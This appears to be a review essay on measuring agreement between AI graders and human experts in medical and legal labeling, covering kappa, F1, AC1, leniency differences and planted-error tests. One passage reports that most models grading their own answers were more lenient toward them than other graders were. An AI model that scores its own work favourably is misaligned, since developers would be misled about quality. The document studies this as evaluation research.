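When a language model marks the criteria, raw agreement with physicians can make it look better than it is. *MAM-AI* (2026) compared five AI graders on 6,853 HealthBench judgments, in which physicians had marked 77% of criteria as met. A grader that marked everything as met would agree with them 77% of the time. Researchers therefore often report macro F1, the average of a score for "met" and a score for "not met":

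F1 for a label = 2 × times both gave the label ÷ (times the physician gave it + times the grader gave it)

The grader that marks everything as met scores 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is only 0.44.

On stricter measures like this one, the better AI graders come close to physicians. Philipp and colleagues compared nine AI graders with the physicians' majority judgment, and Zheng and colleagues tested a general model and a small one trained on physicians' labels. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) asked AI graders and clinicians which of two answers was better, overall and on criteria such as safety.

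| Study and measure | Physicians with one another | AI grader with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues, kappa with the majority | 0.71 | 0.69 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Zheng and colleagues, macro F1 | 0.77 | 0.76 (GPT-5.1), 0.83 (trained on physicians' labels) |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, kappa on safety | 0.31 | 0.31 (Gemma-4-31B) |

On safety, the AI grader agreed with physicians as well as they agreed with each other, but both levels of agreement were low. It did better on overall preference, with a kappa of 0.58, but that test used only the 576 pairs on which all the clinicians had agreed.

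An AI grader can even agree with physicians more than they agree with one another without knowing more medicine. If 80% of physicians would give one answer and 20% the other, two physicians picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A grader that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random physician 80% of the time, even if the majority is wrong. This may be why the grader trained on physicians' labels scored above the physicians in the study by Zheng and colleagues. It could also explain a result in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), where a jury of AI models agreed with expert panels more closely than a second human panel did. (The second panel scored only 30 of the 300 cases.)

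Some AI graders are also much stricter than physicians. In the ClinConsensus data, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. In the MAM-AI comparison, GPT-5's rate was nearly 19 percentage points lower than the physicians'. A strict grader lowers every model's score but may affect rankings less. GPT-5.1 and the grader trained on physicians' labels agreed on four of the top five models. Neither study shows whether the strict graders were wrong or were correctly penalizing omissions that the physicians had let pass. Adjusting a grader until its pass rate matches the physicians' would not settle this, since physician R also has the right pass rate.

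The results also depend on what the grader has to judge. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), AI graders had to tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones. The best usable result on HealthBench came from GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, which ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one 66% of the time. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to review at least 90% of all answers, so the grader would save them almost no work. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another study, in which the best of five AI graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. A developer should therefore check an AI grader separately on each kind of criterion.

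Philipp and colleagues found two further problems with replacing physicians with AI graders. Four of the five models that graded their own answers did so more leniently than graders from other model families, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The AI graders also rarely declined to judge an answer. The typical physician declined to judge about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine AI graders declined at most 0.51% of the time overall, and Gemini 3 Flash, the one closest to the physicians, never did. Developers could use the physicians' refusals to identify answers that need a second opinion, but they would hardly ever get that signal from these graders.

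## Evidence from legal labeling

Much legal work has no equivalent of the biopsy, which can settle some medical disputes. So a developer who pays lawyers to judge a model's answers must first decide what would make a judgment correct.

### Exam keys, senior lawyers and courts

Exams provide the most convenient reference standard because official answers make grading much easier. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, collected 340 law exams from the University of Zurich, along with the professors' answers to the open questions. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers marked a model's answers to questions about statutes against official answers and reached a kappa of 0.88. They thought people without specialised legal knowledge could do this marking reliably, so a high score on such a task is weak evidence that a rater knows the law.

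An answer that differs from the key may also be right. German examiners must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution wrong, as Nagl explains in *SoK* (October 2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers. In a Thai study that Nagl describes, three bar examiners disagreed about some answers because the grading rules did not cover them. Of 26 AI judges, 22 scored in line with the majority's reading or close to it, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. A developer who scores lawyers against a single key would penalise those who share the minority's reading.

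In litigation, the standard for a correct label is often a senior lawyer's opinion. When one side must hand over all documents relevant to a request, the lead attorney decides what "relevant" means and junior reviewers apply that decision to thousands of files. In Coyne's terms, the reviewers act as an extension of the lead attorney.

Court decisions come closest to ground truth. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) turned 24,406 Korean judgments into lists of issues, each with the court's conclusion. They left out criminal cases and others where judges have discretion, such as claims for pain and suffering. This makes the test cleaner, but discretionary questions are among those where a developer most needs an experienced lawyer. Court decisions also provide no ground truth for much strategic advice, such as whether to settle,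 because no court will rule on which option was better.

### Rulings come late, rarely and sometimes change the law

The legal scholar Marc Galanter reported in 2004 that the share of US federal civil cases ending in a trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002. Many of the other cases settle, and judges decide some without a trial. Cases that reach trial usually take more than two years, and an appeal can reverse the result.

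The cases that courts decide are also unusually hard. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that when both sides can predict the outcome, they have good reason to settle and save the cost of a trial. Courts therefore see a disproportionate number of close disputes. Take two invented lawyers who answer legal questions, 90% of which are clear:

| | Accuracy on clear questions | Accuracy on close questions | Overall accuracy |
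|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer S | 97% | 60% | 93% |
| Lawyer T | 80% | 65% | 79% |

If only close questions reach a court, T will look better than S. Weighting cases by their probability of resolving can't correct this if clear questions never get a ruling.

A ruling can also change what counts as correct. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled a 40-year-old doctrine that required courts to defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A lawyer who approved a model's statement of that doctrine in 2023 was right about the law at the time, but would be marked wrong by a developer who scored the answer against the 2024 ruling. A lawyer who rejected the statement in 2023 was wrong about the law, but may have been good at predicting the court. Developers should therefore date each question and specify whether raters are to state the law or predict a court's decision.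 They can ask for predictions as probabilities and score them with a proper scoring rule after the court rules.

### Document review in litigation

Researchers tested legal reviewers long before anyone paid lawyers to grade chatbot responses. Their main measures were recall, the share of relevant documents that a reviewer marks as relevant, and precision, the share of marked documents that are relevant. To compare two reviewers, they used overlap, the number of documents both marked as relevant divided by the number at least one did.

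In 2010, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot studied a review that the phone company Verizon had carried out for the US Department of Justice. It had taken 225 attorneys about four months to go through 1.6 million documents. Two new teams of professional reviewers then independently judged a sample of 5,000:

| Comparison | Same decision | Overlap | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
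| Team A with Team B | 70% | 28% | | |
| Team A with the original review | 76% | 16% | 49% | 20% |
| Team B with the original review | 72% | 16% | 54% | 18% |

The agreement rates in the first column look fairly high only because most documents were irrelevant. The original attorneys had marked about 10% of the sample as relevant, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have agreed with them about 90% of the time. The new teams marked 24% and 29% as relevant, which explains much of their low precision. They may have been too lenient, or the original attorneys may have missed many relevant documents, but we can't tell which from agreement with the original review.

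The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the TREC Legal Track, a series of tests, from 2006 to 2011. In its later years, the track set a clearer standard by having a senior lawyer, known as the topic authority, define relevance for each request and rule on disputed documents. A 2011 article by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack used the 2009 results to compare human reviewers with teams that combined software with limited human review. Across five requests, the human reviewers averaged 59% recall and 32% precision, while the teams averaged 77% recall and 85% precision.

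That comparison favoured the software somewhat. Grossman and Cormack had picked teams with strong results, and Cormack's own university had produced four of the five. The teams could also consult the topic authority at length. On the other hand, the topic authority ruled only on labels that a team appealed, so reviewers' mistakes counted as correct if nobody appealed them.

The variation between requests is more useful for deciding how to weight raters. The reviewers' recall ranged from 25% to 80% and their precision from 5% to 89%. Law students handled two requests and professional reviewers three, and the professionals had both the lowest recall and the highest precision. A reviewer's record on one request may therefore be a poor predictor of their accuracy on the next. In a 2012 follow-up, Grossman and Cormack concluded that most disagreements about relevance came from plain error, not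 from borderline documents. Accuracy weights could reduce such errors, but these studies report results for whole teams, so they don't show whether some individuals were reliably better than others.

### Agreement among lawyers who grade model outputs

Recent studies of AI outputs report agreement ranging from almost none to almost perfect. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) asked people with legal training whether descriptions of invented AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) had law students in Quebec judge whether simplified sentences from insurance contracts kept their legal meaning. *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026) had two people with legal training rate rules of law that a model had drawn from decisions of the EU's highest court. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues,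 2026) had two tax-law specialists rate a model's analyses of Italian tax judgments.

| Study | Raters | Items | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauchemin and colleagues | 5 | 297 sentence pairs | 1–10 | Alpha 0.10 |
| Fan and colleagues | 3 | 50 exam answers | 0–10 | Correlation 0.70, weighted kappa 0.49 |
| Marino and colleagues | 6, with 3 per item | 120 descriptions | 1–5 | Alpha 0.65 |
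| Lee and colleagues | 7, in two groups | 44 answers covering 300 issues | 0–10, calculated from yes-or-no marks | Alpha 0.87 |
| Piccioli and colleagues | 2 | 28 legal issues | 1–5 | AC2 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Xu and colleagues | 2 | 100 statements of law | Mostly 1–3 | AC1 0.96 |

(AC2 is a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses.)

The tasks were too different for these figures to rank the raters by skill. The Korean lawyers had the court's conclusions and only had to check whether a model's answer covered each issue and matched the court. Half of the ten points depended on whether the model had predicted the court's final order, which is fairly easy to check. The law students in Quebec had no reference answers. They saw sentences without the rest of the contract and had to decide how much a change of wording mattered. Such changes can be subtle. In Quebec law, for example,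 a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile.

The students' scale also magnified their differences. They first chose a range (7 to 10 for accurate, 2 to 6 for imprecise, or 1 for clearly wrong), then started from the top of that range and took off a point for each error. Three students who noticed the same single omission could therefore give 9, 5 and 1. Two of the five were consistently stricter than the others. Beauchemin and colleagues see this as a natural result of legal interpretation and average the scores. But an average of 5 could mean that everyone found the sentence imprecise, or that some found it accurate and others clearly wrong.

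Differences in leniency also affected Marino and colleagues' results. Two of their six raters had opposite biases, of −0.92 and +0.60 points, and removing both would have raised alpha from 0.65 to 0.79. The team kept them to avoid excluding people after seeing the results, which was sensible because the increase doesn't show that either rater was wrong. Fan and colleagues' correlation and weighted kappa differ partly because a constant difference in leniency lowers weighted kappa but not the correlation. Their experts' scores for the same answer were 1.95 points apart on average.

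Measured agreement can depend as much on the choice of coefficient as on the lawyers. The students in Quebec agreed 57% of the time on whether a sentence had become easier to read and 60% of the time on what kind of clause it was. The alphas were much further apart, at 0.18 and 0.55, because chance agreement is much less likely with 18 kinds of clause than with four levels of difficulty.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Three legal analysts judged whether cited authorities supported the text, and their labels produced a Fleiss' kappa of −0.07 but an AC1 of 0.85. Those figures would result if, for example, the analysts judged ten citations, all approved eight, and split two to one in favour of the other two. Neither coefficient would show whether the dissenting analyst was right in either case.

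The agreement scores above 0.9 come from studies where most items received top marks. In Piccioli and colleagues' study, the specialists' average scores ranged from 4.3 to 5 out of 5. When rating whether the model had described an issue at the right level of generality, they gave the same score only 64% of the time, but AC2 was still 0.93. They differed more when they listed the issues in 20 judgments themselves. One found 47 issues, and the other found 37 of those. Lawyers may therefore agree that a model's list is good while disagreeing about what it leaves out.

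A poor judge can also reach high agreement of this kind. Two of the three AI judges that Xu and colleagues tested gave every statement full marks. The third reached an AC1 of 0.91 with one expert and 0.93 with the other, but its scores did not differ significantly between statements from well-established cases and those from recent cases. The experts rated statements from well-established cases at 2.66 out of 3 on average and those from recent cases at 2.35.

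### What raised agreement

One way to increase agreement is to have lawyers judge smaller pieces. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked two legal experts to assess 150 answers to questions about contracts. They first rated each answer as a whole on five-point scales. In the other condition, a language model split the answer into separate claims, and the experts marked each claim as correct, incorrect or irrelevant and added anything important that was missing. The share of answers on which they gave the same score was:

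| | Whole answer | Separate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 77% | 88% |
| Relevance | 53% | 54% |

Enguehard and colleagues attribute the difference to relevance being subjective. Another likely reason is that the relevance score accounts for omissions, and splitting an answer into claims doesn't help two lawyers agree on what the answer should have included. The percentages also include agreement by chance.

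Point schemes also reduce disagreement between exam graders. In a German study that Nagl reports, the spread between graders of a mock exam was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one. Lee and colleagues also found that AI judges agreed more when they marked separate issues than when they gave one overall score, but they didn't repeat this comparison with lawyers.

More structure doesn't always produce more accurate judgments. JudgmentBench, another study in Nagl's survey, used answers that a model had written at three levels of quality, so the researchers knew the intended order. Practising attorneys' rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with that order when they compared answers in pairs, but 0.15 when they scored answers against rubrics. Nagl cautions that the better answers were better in every respect, which makes pairwise comparison unusually easy, and that nobody had validated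 the rubrics. Still, the result gives developers a good reason to test both formats on answers of known quality before choosing the one with higher agreement.

### Has anyone measured individual lawyers?

Nagl's survey compares 19 studies of automatic graders for legal answers. Seven report no measure of how consistent the human graders were, and the others mostly report agreement between graders. None of the survey's 19 entries gives each lawyer's accuracy or describes weighting grades by it. Where several people graded the same answer, the studies typically used an average or a majority vote.

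Averaging several graders' grades makes them more stable but can't remove mistakes the graders share. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays in 1968, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had one of 0.96.

Researchers have compared lawyers' judgments with real outcomes, but mostly for forecasts. In 2004, Theodore Ruger and colleagues reported that legal experts had correctly predicted 59% of the US Supreme Court's decisions to affirm or reverse during one term. A simple statistical model got 75% right. In 2010, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues published a study of 481 American litigators who had each named a minimum goal for a case and estimated the chance of achieving it. The result fell short of the goal in 44% of cases. The lawyers were overconfident on average, and those with more experience were no better calibrated. Because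 each lawyer gave an estimate for only one case, the study could not identify the best forecasters. A lawyer who predicts judges' decisions poorly may also still be able to spot a misquoted statute.

Some recent projects already have material for a more direct test. *Is this Citation on Point?* altered real citations so that they no longer supported the text, in some cases by changing only the page number. It compared the analysts' verdicts with the expected ones, but used the results to check the alterations, not to score each analyst. Marino and colleagues had a model write some descriptions that complied with the AI Act and others that broke it in specified ways, then treated the lawyers' ratings as the standard. A developer could instead confirm that the model had written the intended breach into the text, then measure how often each lawyer found it.

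The planted-error test suggested for physicians would also suit lawyers, if each error is clearly wrong under the law, such as a missed filing deadline or reliance on an overruled case. A lawyer who catches 80 of 100 planted errors has a true detection rate of roughly 71% to 87%. When a question has more than one defensible answer, the organisers should accept every such answer. Nagl notes that AI judges chosen for how well they matched a single forced label performed up to 31% worse than they might have.

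The researchers could add forecasts of rulings due within a few months, scored separately because they test a different skill. They would hold back some of the data to compare weighted votes with equal votes. Nagl recommends splitting the data by task, because a new answer to a familiar exam question is a much easier test than a new question. The researchers should also report how often the weights overrule the only lawyer who caught an error.
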